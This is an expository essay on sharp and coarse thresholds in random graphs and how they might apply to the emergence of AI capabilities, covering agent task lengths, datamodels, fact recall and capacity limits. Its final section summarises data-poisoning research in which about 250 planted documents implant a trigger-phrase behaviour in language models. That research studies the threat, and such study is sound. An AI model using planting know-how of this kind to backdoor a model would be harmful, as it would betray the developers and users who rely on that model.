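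In one of their counterexamples, each variable can be 1, 2 or 3. Two thirds of the constraints, which we can call links, require that either both variables equal 1 or neither does. The other third require the two variables to differ. Any set of constraints with one cycle is satisfiable, because three values are enough to make neighbouring variables differ all the way around an odd cycle.

Suppose each variable is in c constraints on average, with c between 1.5 and 3. The links then join a positive fraction of the variables into one giant component, in which either every variable equals 1 or none does. Some constraint almost certainly requires two variables in this component to differ, so none of them can equal 1. Every variable in the component must then be 2 or 3, which makes any odd cycle of "differ" constraints within it contradictory. Such a cycle appears with probability bounded away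 from 0 and 1, so the threshold is coarse.

The cycle is a booster but not a witness, since it causes a contradiction only in combination with the giant component around it. This is consistent with Friedgut's theorem, because one can recognise nearly all the relevant cycles from a bounded number of constraints. A variable that starts a long chain of links is very likely in the giant component, so an odd cycle with a long chain at every variable can serve as a witness in the approximating property.

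A complete classification would be difficult. Hatami and Molloy construct a family of problems with five values per variable in which the threshold is sharp or coarse depending on whether random graphs of a certain density are 3-colourable. Classifying every problem in the family would require knowing exactly where the threshold for 3-colourability lies.

Unequal variable frequencies can make a threshold coarse even when the form of the constraints doesn't. Ordinary random 2-SAT has a sharp threshold at one clause per variable. Suppose instead that, when variables are drawn for the clauses, two special variables each have probability 3/√n per draw and the rest are equally likely as one another. With a million variables, each special variable has a 0.3% chance per draw, compared with about one in a million for each of the others.

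The four possible clauses on the two special variables cannot all be satisfied at once. All four are present about 12% of the time with 200,000 clauses, 49% with 400,000 and 89% with 800,000. If the number of clauses grows in proportion to n, these probabilities stay the same, so the threshold is coarse. In general, the type of threshold for 2-SAT with unequal frequencies depends on the ratio of the largest variable probability squared to the sum of the squares of all the variable probabilities. The threshold is coarse if this ratio stays at least some positive constant as n grows, and sharp if it tends to zero.

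## How gradual is a coarse threshold?

In the 2-SAT example with two special variables, quadrupling the number of clauses raises the probability of a contradiction from 12% to 89%. Other coarse thresholds are much steeper. We can compare them by their window ratio, which is the density at which a property has probability 90% divided by the density at which it has probability 10%. As we saw earlier, this ratio tends to 1 for a sharp threshold and is at most 22 for every monotone property.

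### Larger witnesses give steeper curves

A graph H is strictly balanced if every smaller graph inside it has fewer edges per vertex than H. Triangles and all larger complete graphs are strictly balanced. Suppose H has v vertices and e edges, and let a be the number of ways to rearrange its vertices that leave its edges in place. If p = c·n^(−v/e), the number of copies of H in the random graph has a limiting Poisson distribution with mean c^e/a. *Monadic second-order properties of very sparse random graphs* (2016) restates this classical result.

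With a mean of m, the chance of at least one copy is 1−e^(−m). It reaches 10% at m = ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and 90% at m = ln 10, or about 2.303. The expected number of copies therefore has to grow by a factor of 21.9, whatever H is. Since the expected number is proportional to p^e, the window ratio is

21.9^(1/e).

The number of symmetries affects where the threshold lies, but it cancels out of the ratio.

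| Graph to be contained | Edges | Window ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 1 | 21.9 |
| Two edges sharing a vertex | 2 | 4.67 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2.80 |
| K₄ | 6 | 1.67 |
| K₅ | 10 | 1.36 |
| K₆ | 15 | 1.23 |

The formula can fail for graphs that are not strictly balanced. For example, K₄ with a tail has seven edges, so the formula gives a ratio of 1.55. But the tail hardly matters, as we saw earlier, so the true ratio is 1.67, the same as for K₄.

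Two disjoint triangles have six edges, as many as K₄. The pair is balanced but not strictly balanced, because a single triangle has the same number of edges per vertex. In the limit, the graph contains such a pair whenever it has at least two triangles. The chance of that rises from 10% to 90% as the expected number of triangles goes from 0.53 to 3.89, a factor of 7.3. The window ratio is the cube root of 7.3, or 1.94.

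### A lower bound for every local property

Friedgut and colleagues proved that if every witness for a property has at most k elements, then μ_p(A)/p^k never increases as p grows. The result does not require a graph, symmetry or a Poisson limit. It follows from the inequality p·dμ_p(A)/dp ≤ k·μ_p(A), which we obtained earlier by counting pivotal elements. Dividing by μ_p(A) shows that the logarithm of the probability rises at most k times as fast as the logarithm of p.

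Between 10% and 90%, the probability grows ninefold, so p^k must grow at least ninefold too. The window ratio is therefore at least

9^(1/k).

For k = 3 this is 2.08, and for k = 10 it is 1.25. Friedgut and colleagues state the result for the lower part of the window, between probability ε and probability 1/2. The density at which the property has probability ε must be below p_c by at least a fraction 1−(2ε)^(1/k) of p_c. With k = 3 and ε = 10%, the gap must be at least 41.5% of p_c. For the property of containing a triangle, the actual gap is 46.6%.

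The bound is exact for a property with a single witness of k elements, whose probability is p^k. For example, a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3 has probability 10% at p = 0.464 and 90% at p = 0.965, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio for a triangle anywhere in a large graph is higher, at 2.80, because many of the extra triangles that come with a higher p appear in graphs that already have one. Those triangles raise the expected number of triangles but not the probability of at least one.

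We can also use the bound to infer witness size from a measured curve. If a property has a window ratio of 1.1, at least one of its witnesses has 24 or more elements. A close approximation also needs a large witness. If another property's probability stays within one percentage point of the first's throughout the window, it grows from at most 11% to at least 89%, or at least 8.1-fold, so that property must have a witness of 22 or more elements.

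### Sharp thresholds in finite graphs

The limiting formula for connectivity gives a probability of 10% at p = (ln n − 0.83)/n and 90% at p = (ln n + 2.25)/n. The window ratio is therefore about

(ln n + 2.25)/(ln n − 0.83).

This is 1.51 for a thousand vertices, 1.24 for a million and 1.16 for a billion. A more precise formula in *On the Asymptotics of the Connectivity Probability of Erdos-Renyi Graphs* (2025) lowers the figure for a thousand vertices only from 1.508 to 1.505.

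On a thousand vertices, the probability of containing a K₅ rises from 10% to 90% between p ≈ 0.041 and p ≈ 0.056, a ratio of 1.36. So at this size, the coarse K₅ threshold is narrower than the sharp connectivity threshold, relative to p_c. (In absolute terms the K₅ window is wider, but its p_c is about seven times as large.)

The order reverses at about 12,000 vertices. For K₆ it reverses at about 1.7 million. For K₁₀, which has 45 edges and a window ratio of 1.07, it reverses only beyond 10¹⁹ vertices.

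This is again because of how the expected counts change with p. A 1% increase in p lowers the expected number of isolated vertices near the connectivity threshold by roughly ln n per cent, and raises the expected number of copies of a graph with e edges by roughly e per cent. So the threshold for connectivity on n vertices is about as steep as the threshold for a local property whose witnesses have ln n edges. For a thousand vertices, ln n is about 7, which is between the number of edges in K₄ (6) and in K₅ (10).

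In very small graphs, the limiting results can be badly wrong. *Non-Asymptotic Connectivity of Random Graphs and Their Unions* (2019) gives the example of three vertices with p = 1/2. Only four of the eight equally likely graphs are connected, even though p is 37% above (ln 3)/3 and a large graph that far above ln n/n is almost certainly connected. For three vertices, the window ratio is 4.1 for connectivity and 2.08 for containing a triangle.

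"Sharp" and "coarse" describe limits, so we need curves for several sizes to tell which term applies. As the graph grows from a thousand to a million vertices, the window ratio for connectivity falls from 1.51 to 1.24, while the ratio for K₅ stays at about 1.36.

### Success rates and error rates

How gradual a curve looks also depends on what we plot it against. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step does. The only witness is the full set of n steps, so the probability of success is pⁿ and the window ratio is exactly 9^(1/n). For a task with 100 steps, p has to rise from 0.977 to 0.999, an increase of 2.2%, to take the probability of success from 10% to 90%. As n grows, the ratio tends to 1, so the threshold is sharp.

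But over the same range the error rate, 1−p, falls from 2.28% to 0.105%, a factor of almost 22. The task fails if at least one step goes wrong, so a single error is a witness for failure. This makes failure local in the errors, even though success is global in the correct steps. If we take the error rate as the density, failure is the same property as "at least one element is present", and its threshold is coarse for the same reason.

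Kalai and Safra's definition avoids the ambiguity by comparing the window with the smaller of p_c and 1−p_c. For 100 steps, p_c is 0.993 and the window is about three times as wide as 1−p_c, so by this definition the threshold is coarse on either scale.

Liu and Meng use this example to show that their hypothesis has to change when p is close to 1. If p = 1−1/n, the task has one error on average and succeeds about 37% of the time. Its total influence, in the redrawing convention, stays bounded and tends to 2/e, or about 0.74. But no property with small witnesses approximates "every step goes right", because any property with a witness of at most w elements has probability at least p^w, which tends to 1 for fixed w, and a property with no witnesses never holds. Friedgut's conjecture remains true because it assumes a bounded relative slope, and here the relative slope is n·pⁿ, which grows in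 proportion to n. Measured against the error rate, the relative slope of failure stays near 0.37.

If a system halves its per-step error rate at regular intervals, it is natural to measure its progress in halvings. Going from 10% to 90% success on a task then takes about four and a half halvings, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. The number of steps mainly affects when the rise begins.

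The factor of 22 also appears if we fix the error rate and vary the length of the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled results from the research organisation METR by assuming that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, tasks with a 10% success rate are 21.9 times as long as those with a 90% success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count steps instead of minutes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the tasks it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

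Real agents follow this model only roughly. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent may recover from an error, and one error may make others more or less likely. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a separate reasoning stage made more mistakes when their earlier output contained mistakes, while models with such a stage did not.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a constant failure rate per unit of length gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy held up and then dropped abruptly at some length. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found a much larger departure. They had 19 models carry out chains of 20 dependent software operations, and excluded the worlds that contained most of the chains no model ever passed. Multiplying the success rates for the separate operations gave a predicted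 success rate of 41.4%, but 74.4% of runs succeeded. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't check every intermediate step. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early operations in a chain tends to handle the later ones.

Fits to METR's data also suggest a more gradual curve than Ord's original model. They model the probability of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ = 1 gives a constant failure rate. The ratio of the 10% length to the 90% length is then 21.9^(1/κ), the same formula as for graphs, with κ in place of the number of edges. Estimates of κ for leading models range from 0.6 to 0.9, which gives ratios from about 170 down to 31. Ord has since accepted that κ is below 1 and notes that the tasks agents can complete 99% of the time are probably shorter than the constant-rate model implies.

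A κ below 1 can arise if agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that it can also arise if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Agents then fail early on the hard tasks, so the successes at long lengths come mostly from easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which repeated runs clearly favoured a falling failure rate, though the analysis rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

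### Smooth probabilities and sudden outcomes

At a coarse threshold, the probability of a property rises gradually, but any one graph either has the property or lacks it. Perkins describes a construction that shows both. Each possible edge gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the graph at density p consists of the edges whose numbers are at most p. As p increases, edges appear one by one and never disappear. At some density, an edge completes the first triangle, and the graph contains a triangle from then on.

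The curve of μ_p(A) shows how the density of this jump varies from one set of random numbers to another. On a million vertices, in the middle 80% of cases, the first triangle appears between p = 0.86 and 2.4 millionths, and the graph becomes connected between 13.0 and 16.1 millionths. Both changes are sudden in any one graph, but in relative terms we can predict the density for connectivity much more precisely than the density for the first triangle.

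Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained many models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers and a group that had not. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of models with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. One exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful models suddenly appeared. The successful models also became more accurate with size, so success was less clear-cut than whether a graph contains a triangle.

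They saw the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers with 80 different seeds and continued training each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher.

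In Perkins's construction, the graph keeps its edges as the density increases, whereas a model of a new size is a separate random draw. If we independently draw large random graphs at p = 1.5/n and p = 2/n, they have a 43% and a 74% chance of containing a triangle, respectively. About 11% of the time, the sparser graph has a triangle and the denser one has none. Likewise, when researchers train only one model at each size, a capability can appear at one size and be missing at the next, even though the chance of learning it has increased.

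## What would it mean for an AI capability to be local?

The theorems on coarse thresholds concern random sets, so applying them to an AI capability requires choosing the random elements, the density p at which they are present, and the yes-or-no event that counts as success. The elements could be training documents, separate skills or the steps of a task. Whether a capability is local can depend on these choices.

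Suppose a task consists of applying one rule a thousand times without a mistake, and any one of several thousand documents is enough to teach a model the rule. If the elements are documents, a single document is a witness for success, but if they are correct steps, the only witness has a thousand elements. By contrast, recalling a date takes one step, but a model might learn the date only if its training data include at least 500 of the 1,000 documents that mention it. If each document is present with probability p, the chance that at least 500 are present rises from 10% to 90% between p = 0.48 and p = 0.52.

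The choice of success event matters just as much. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each question has its own particular document that a model must have seen to answer it. The chance of answering any given question correctly is p, so each question has a coarse threshold. But the chance of answering at least half of them correctly is below 0.1% at p = 0.45 and above 99.9% at p = 0.55.

### Training on a random part of a dataset

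One kind of experiment matches the mathematics almost exactly. The experimenter includes each of N training examples independently with probability p, trains a model on the resulting set and checks its answer to one test item. Whether the answer is correct depends on which examples are included, just as whether a random graph contains a triangle depends on which edges are present. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses this set-up to apply the p-biased Fourier expansion to machine learning.

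They were explaining a result from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts the outcome of training from the list of examples included. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training pictures. (Each half had a fixed size, as in Erdős and Rényi's version of the random graph.) For each test picture they fitted a linear datamodel, which gives every training picture a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those included. It predicted the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The correlation between predicted and actual margins, averaged over repeated training runs, was above 0.99.

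We need repeated runs because training is random, and the same examples can lead to a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. To get a yes-or-no event, we can count an item as a success if its average margin is positive, as Ilyas and colleagues do. Or we can fix all the randomness in training and study a single model, as in Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025).

Saunshi and colleagues proved that the weights in the best linear datamodel are average influences. The weight of an example equals the average change in the outcome when we add that example to a random training set that lacks it. If the outcome is success, coded as 1 or 0, the Margulis–Russo formula implies that the weights add up to the slope of the success curve. Hence

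relative slope at p = p × (sum of the datamodel's weights at p).

A datamodel fitted to success at one density shows how fast success rises with density at that point, without any training at other densities. This requires that each training example be included independently and that the datamodel be fitted without the usual penalty on large weights.

A datamodel fitted to the margin doesn't give this slope, because the margin can change steadily while success jumps. If the margin were exactly linear, success would be a weighted vote among the training examples. Such a vote is local only if a few examples carry enough weight to decide the outcome. Saunshi and colleagues analyse the simplest non-local case, in which success requires training on more than half of some group of related examples.

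Suppose the group has 101 examples and p = 0.7. Success is then almost certain, and any one example is decisive in only about one in 77,000 training sets. Deleting 51 of the examples would lower the success rate to zero, but adding up their separate influences gives a predicted drop of less than 0.05 percentage points. Saunshi and colleagues also found that linear datamodels fit worst when the average margin was close to zero, which is where success is most uncertain and so where its threshold lies.

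### What a gradual rise would imply

Suppose the pool of examples grows, and at every size the chance of success on some item rises gradually with p, over a window whose width is comparable to the critical value. Then the relative slope is bounded at some p in that window. If success is also monotone, Liu and Meng's theorem gives a list of example sets, each of bounded size, such that the model succeeds almost exactly when its training data contain at least one set on the list. As with graphs, including one particular set from the list makes success almost certain.

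If p stays away from 0 and 1, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, Friedgut's 1998 theorem on juntas gives the stronger conclusion that a bounded number of particular examples nearly determines success.

Saunshi and colleagues suggest that a trained network probably doesn't change much when its training set grows by 20%. For success on a single item, this amounts to guessing that the relative slope is bounded, which is the theorem's hypothesis. Their majority example shows that the guess can fail for particular items.

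Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe witnesses in training data directly, though they don't use the word. In their simplest model, a query has a support set of training sources, and the trained model answers correctly exactly when all of them are present. In another version, the query needs k facts and several interchangeable sources provide each fact. A witness then consists of k sources, one for each fact. If every fact has g sources, the probability of success is

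(1 − (1−p)^g)^k.

With three facts and 1,000 sources for each, this probability rises from 10% at p = 0.062% to 90% at p = 0.34%. The window ratio is about 5.4 and stays near that value as g, the number of sources per fact, grows, so the threshold is coarse.

A linear datamodel can't represent facts that are useful only together, so Heidari and colleagues use sums of products instead. They tested this on small transformers that had to apply three relations in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 24 groups, some of which taught the same relation. They trained models on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible combinations of groups, and one of their datamodels had 89% lower error than a linear one.

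Experiments that remove data measure something other than the size of a witness. Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test picture as the smallest set of training pictures whose removal makes classifiers get it wrong on average. For about half of the 300 test pictures they checked, they estimated a support of at most 250 pictures, or 0.5% of the training set. But a small data support doesn't imply a small witness. If success requires all of 1,000 examples, the data support has one element and the witness has 1,000. Conversely, if any one of 1,000 examples is enough, the data support has 1,000 elements and the witness has one.

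### Skills and pieces of text

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer a second translation. They imagine a random graph with skills on one side and texts on the other. Each text is linked to k randomly chosen skills that a reader needs to understand it. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands a text. The model's competence at a skill is the fraction of questions it answers correctly on texts that need that skill, and competence at a combination of skills is defined the same way.

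Arora and Goyal take the rate at which a model's errors decrease from empirical scaling laws rather than modeling training, and they allow the errors to fall on any texts. They use random graph theory to bound how concentrated the errors can be on a few skills. For instance, if a model fails on a tenth of the texts and each text needs eight skills, their theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 31%. Halving the share of failed texts lowers this bound to 16% and guarantees that pairs of skills reach at least the level previously guaranteed for single skills.

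Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence". It isn't a coarse threshold in Friedgut's sense, though, because competence is a fraction and the errors can follow any pattern. Nothing in the model is a witness until we add a rule for when the model succeeds. Here are two possible rules:

- The elements are skills. A model has mastered each skill with probability p and understands a text only if it has mastered all k skills. The witness is that set of k skills, and success has probability p^k.
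- The elements are training texts. A model learns a skill from any one text that uses it and can then combine the skills it has learned. A witness for a combination of t skills has at most t texts, and the curve is close to the one for facts with interchangeable sources.

A stricter rule would require a single training text to contain the whole combination. This would make the witness even smaller, but it conflicts with the theory's main point. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered combinations of eight, far more than any training set could contain, and Arora and Goyal argue that a model trained on ten trillion tokens could be proficient at most of them.

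*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) uses a similar graph but a different rule. It links two skills if the training texts connect them often enough, and a model can combine several skills if a path of links joins every pair. This appears to make the ability to combine skills global, because the path between two typical skills gets longer as the number of skills grows.

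Whether a capability is global depends on which event counts as success. If each skill has c links on average and the links are random, the chance that a path joins two given skills is 10% at c = 1.20 and 90% at c = 3.13, however many skills there are, so the threshold is coarse. This event also has small approximate witnesses made of long chains of links, as in Hatami and Molloy's example with a giant component. But the event "at least half of all skills are in one component" has a sharp threshold at c = 1.39.

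Nayak and Varshney plot accuracy against model size, and for a task that uses skills of only one level, accuracy rises in a steep step. This is partly because their rule for linking two skills at the highest level requires about 1,100 separate connections between the concepts behind them, so the links appear within a narrow range of model sizes.

### Assumptions

The theorem assumes that the elements are independent, that adding elements never turns success into failure, and that the structure belongs to a family that grows without limit. Real training meets these conditions approximately at best. Documents come in clusters and near-duplicates, and developers select them deliberately. More data can also hurt. In Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels, the training pictures with the most negative weights tend to resemble the test picture but have a different label. And a developer usually trains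 one model on one dataset, for which "bounded size" has no definite meaning. The theorem can suggest which experiments to run, but it doesn't predict the curve of any capability.

### A small chosen set or a few per cent more data

The booster argument suggests one such experiment. An experimenter would choose a density at which a model succeeds about half the time, then compare the effect of adding a small, carefully chosen set of examples with that of adding a few per cent more examples at random. If the threshold is coarse, then at some density in the window, some set of bounded size can raise the success rate more than the random addition does, however many examples the random addition contains. If the threshold is sharp, the random addition eventually takes the success rate close to 100%.

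The table applies the test to two of the rules above, in a pool of a million documents.

| What success requires | Density p | Success rate | With three chosen documents | With 10% more random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source for each of three facts, with 1,000 sources per fact | 0.158% | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| At least 500 of 1,000 relevant documents | 50% | 51% | 55% | 99.9% |

In the first row, the random addition is about 158 documents, and three chosen documents have a much larger effect. In the second row, the random addition is 50,000 documents.

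About 200 training runs under each condition would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points at two standard errors. That is practical for small image classifiers, which Ilyas and colleagues could train in 17 seconds each. For language models, using smaller models as stand-ins may help. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) compared models trained on ten different data distributions and found that the losses of 57-million-parameter models generally tracked those of 760-million-parameter models closely. But the losses tracked each other even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing, and a model that never succeeds can't be used to test what makes success more likely.

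Finding the right set is harder than testing it. Suppose three particular examples are jointly necessary and sufficient, and p is 10%. Adding one of them raises the success rate by only one percentage point on average, because the other two are both present only 1% of the time, so a search that scores examples separately could easily overlook all three. Interchangeable sources cause the opposite problem for methods that start from the full dataset. *MAGIC* predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly in its experiments, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation this takes when there are many test items. Both methods add up the effects of separate examples. If any one of ten sources is enough, removing a single source has almost no effect, so the predicted effect of removing all ten is also close to zero.

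*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a correction for such overlaps and tests it by retraining 50-million-parameter language models on different subsets of a text collection. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the actual results, compared with 0.17 for the best earlier method tested. Predictions this accurate can suggest candidate sets, but only retraining can confirm them.

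Finding a small set of training examples that produces a capability isn't enough to show that the capability is local. Adding the test question and its answer would help with almost any test item. Similarly, a triangle on three named vertices could guarantee a graph property that otherwise depended on connectivity. The added examples should therefore come from the original pool. We also need to check how often the training sets that succeeded already contained a set of the same kind. If they rarely did, the set is a shortcut and doesn't explain how models usually succeed. The comparison should then be repeated with larger pools, because "small" has to mean that the set's size stays bounded as the pool grows.

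### From density to compute

Graphs of AI progress usually have training compute on the horizontal axis, not the density of some random set. To convert between them, assume that p grows in proportion to compute^b for some constant b > 0. Multiplying p by r then requires multiplying compute by

r^(1/b).

The value of b depends on what the elements are, not on the theory of thresholds. If the elements are training examples from a fixed pool, p is proportional to the amount of data. Nayak and Varshney derive from their model that data and model size should grow at the same rate as compute increases, which agrees with an earlier empirical rule. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so b is about 1/2, and squaring a window ratio gives the corresponding ratio in compute. A curve like the one for triangles, with a ratio of 2.8, would span a factor of 7.8 in compute. The factor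 would be 29 for three facts with many interchangeable sources, and about 480 for a single fact with many sources.

The conversion never turns a sharp threshold into a coarse one, because if r tends to 1, so does r^(1/b). But at any particular size, a small b can make a sharp threshold look gradual. For example, the window ratio for connectivity on a million vertices is 1.24, which becomes 8.6 if b is 1/10.

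The same formula works for an error rate that falls in proportion to compute^(−b). Making the model and its training data each ten times larger takes 100 times the compute and, under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, roughly halves the avoidable part of the prediction loss. If the error rate per step fell at the same pace, b would be about 0.15. Going from 10% to 90% success on a long task requires cutting the error rate 22-fold, which would take nearly a billion times as much compute.

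## Which AI capabilities look local, and which do not?

A capability is most likely to be local if a few documents, attempts or errors can determine the outcome. Recall of a rare fact is the easiest candidate to study, because researchers can count the training documents that contain the fact.

### Recalling a rare fact

For recall of a fact, the elements are training documents, and a witness is a set of documents just large enough to teach the model the fact. Suppose many documents state the fact and the training data include each one independently with the same small probability. If one document is enough, the expected number included has to grow 22-fold to raise the chance of recall from 10% to 90%. The factor is 2.3 if the model needs ten documents, 1.3 if it needs 100, and 1.08 if it needs 1,000. Recall is local in all these cases, as long as the number needed doesn't grow with the pool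 of documents, but on most graphs the rise would look like a jump when the model needs 100 or 1,000.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

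They tested whether the documents caused the difference by deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what remained. Its accuracy was much lower than that of a model trained on the full data on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It was only slightly lower on questions that had few, because the full-data model already did badly on them. Questions about rare facts aren't simply harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

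The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both parts of each fact. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored between 26% and 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and between 79% and 89% on the rest.

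Larger models need fewer mentions of a topic in their training data to cite real papers on it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (*Predictable Confabulations*, 2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. In their fit to 16 of the models, the odds that a reference has the exact title of a real paper grow eightfold when the model has ten times as many parameters, but only 1.7-fold when the topic has ten times as many works. At those rates, raising the probability of an exact match from 10% to 90% takes about 130 times as many parameters or 280 million times as many works.

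These curves are much too gradual to be the threshold of any single fact. If extra documents never hurt, and a fact has a 25% chance of recall at some density, then tripling the density raises the chance to at least 1−0.75³, or 58%, by the argument that superimposes independent copies of a random set. For BLOOM, a similar rise took a thousandfold increase in relevant documents. So facts must differ greatly in how many documents they need, and the measured curve averages over them. That average would look much the same whether each fact had a wide window or a very narrow one.

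*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia is more accurate when the training data mention the subject of a question more often, and also when they more often use the particular name that appears in the question. A set of documents may therefore be a witness for one wording of a question but not for another.

Extra documents can also reduce recall. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another. After the twentieth, the model correctly answered only 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen if the training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 36.8% if it had used varied examples. Later facts had displaced earlier ones, so recall wasn't monotone. The order of training also matters here,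 whereas the random sets in Friedgut's theorem have no order.

### Facts that compete for capacity

Knowledge of facts can also appear abruptly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%.

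A model with 410 million parameters behaved similarly with 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%, where it saw each biography about 100 times. But when Gu and colleagues lowered the share to 20% and trained for longer, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 200 times. At that share, even seeing each biography 3,000 times wasn't enough for the smaller model.

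This is strong evidence against a simple view that facts are local. If some fixed number of mentions were a witness, 200 mentions should have done at least as well as 100.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the average prediction error over all the data, so the best use of capacity is wherever each unit reduces that error most. If a fact is rare, using the capacity for web text reduces the error more than storing the fact does. Above a certain frequency, storing the fact becomes worthwhile. All the biographies in the experiment were equally frequent, so they crossed this threshold together. When the training data consist only of such facts, none of the capacity is needed for other data, and the number of facts learned rises smoothly with model size.

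The theory predicts that the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. The number of mentions needed is the threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the training set. If the training set grows in proportion to the model, as in the usual compute-optimal rule, that number falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in model size, so the witnesses stay bounded. If the training set grows but the model doesn't, the number of mentions needed grows in proportion to the training set, and the threshold becomes sharp.

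So whether facts are local depends on how developers scale their models. This conclusion extrapolates a fit on small models to much larger ones, and most of the evidence comes from artificial biographies. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, and Gu and colleagues expect this variation to blur the jump for a collection of facts but not the threshold for each fact. They found similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the effect isn't confined to facts.

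Competition also violates the assumption that more data never hurts. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues discarded some of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the others more often. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 24%, and keeping 56% raised it to about 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. A document that teaches one fact can therefore prevent a model from learning many others.

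### Behaviour planted by a few hundred documents

Planted behaviour gives the clearest evidence of a witness whose size stays bounded as the training set grows. The elements are documents written to make a model behave in a particular way when it meets a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 such documents were enough to plant the behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted share fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%.

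Suppose planted documents enter the training data at random and the behaviour appears once their number passes some fixed value between 100 and 250. The chance of the behaviour then rises from 10% to 90% as the expected number of planted documents grows by 18% to 29%. This is a coarse threshold by Friedgut's definition, because the percentage stays the same however large the training set is. But a coarse threshold gives little warning when the witness, here the set of planted documents needed, is large. Someone who doubled the number of documents at each step would see no success and then nearly full success.

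The result seems to conflict with the biography experiments, in which frequency mattered more than the number of appearances. Part of the explanation is that Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and data together, and the biography results also predict a nearly constant number in that case. But they also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. If frequency alone had mattered, the number of documents needed would have quadrupled. It grew at most 2.5-fold, since 100 documents were never enough and 250 always were.

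In other settings, inserted text has less effect when the training set is larger. *Hubble* (2025) establishes this dilution in its core experiment, which compares eight models with one or eight billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without the inserted text. One possible reason for the difference is that a planted behaviour is a simple rule, whereas a large collection of facts takes up a lot of capacity. If so, a bounded witness would be more likely for a simple habit than for a body of knowledge.

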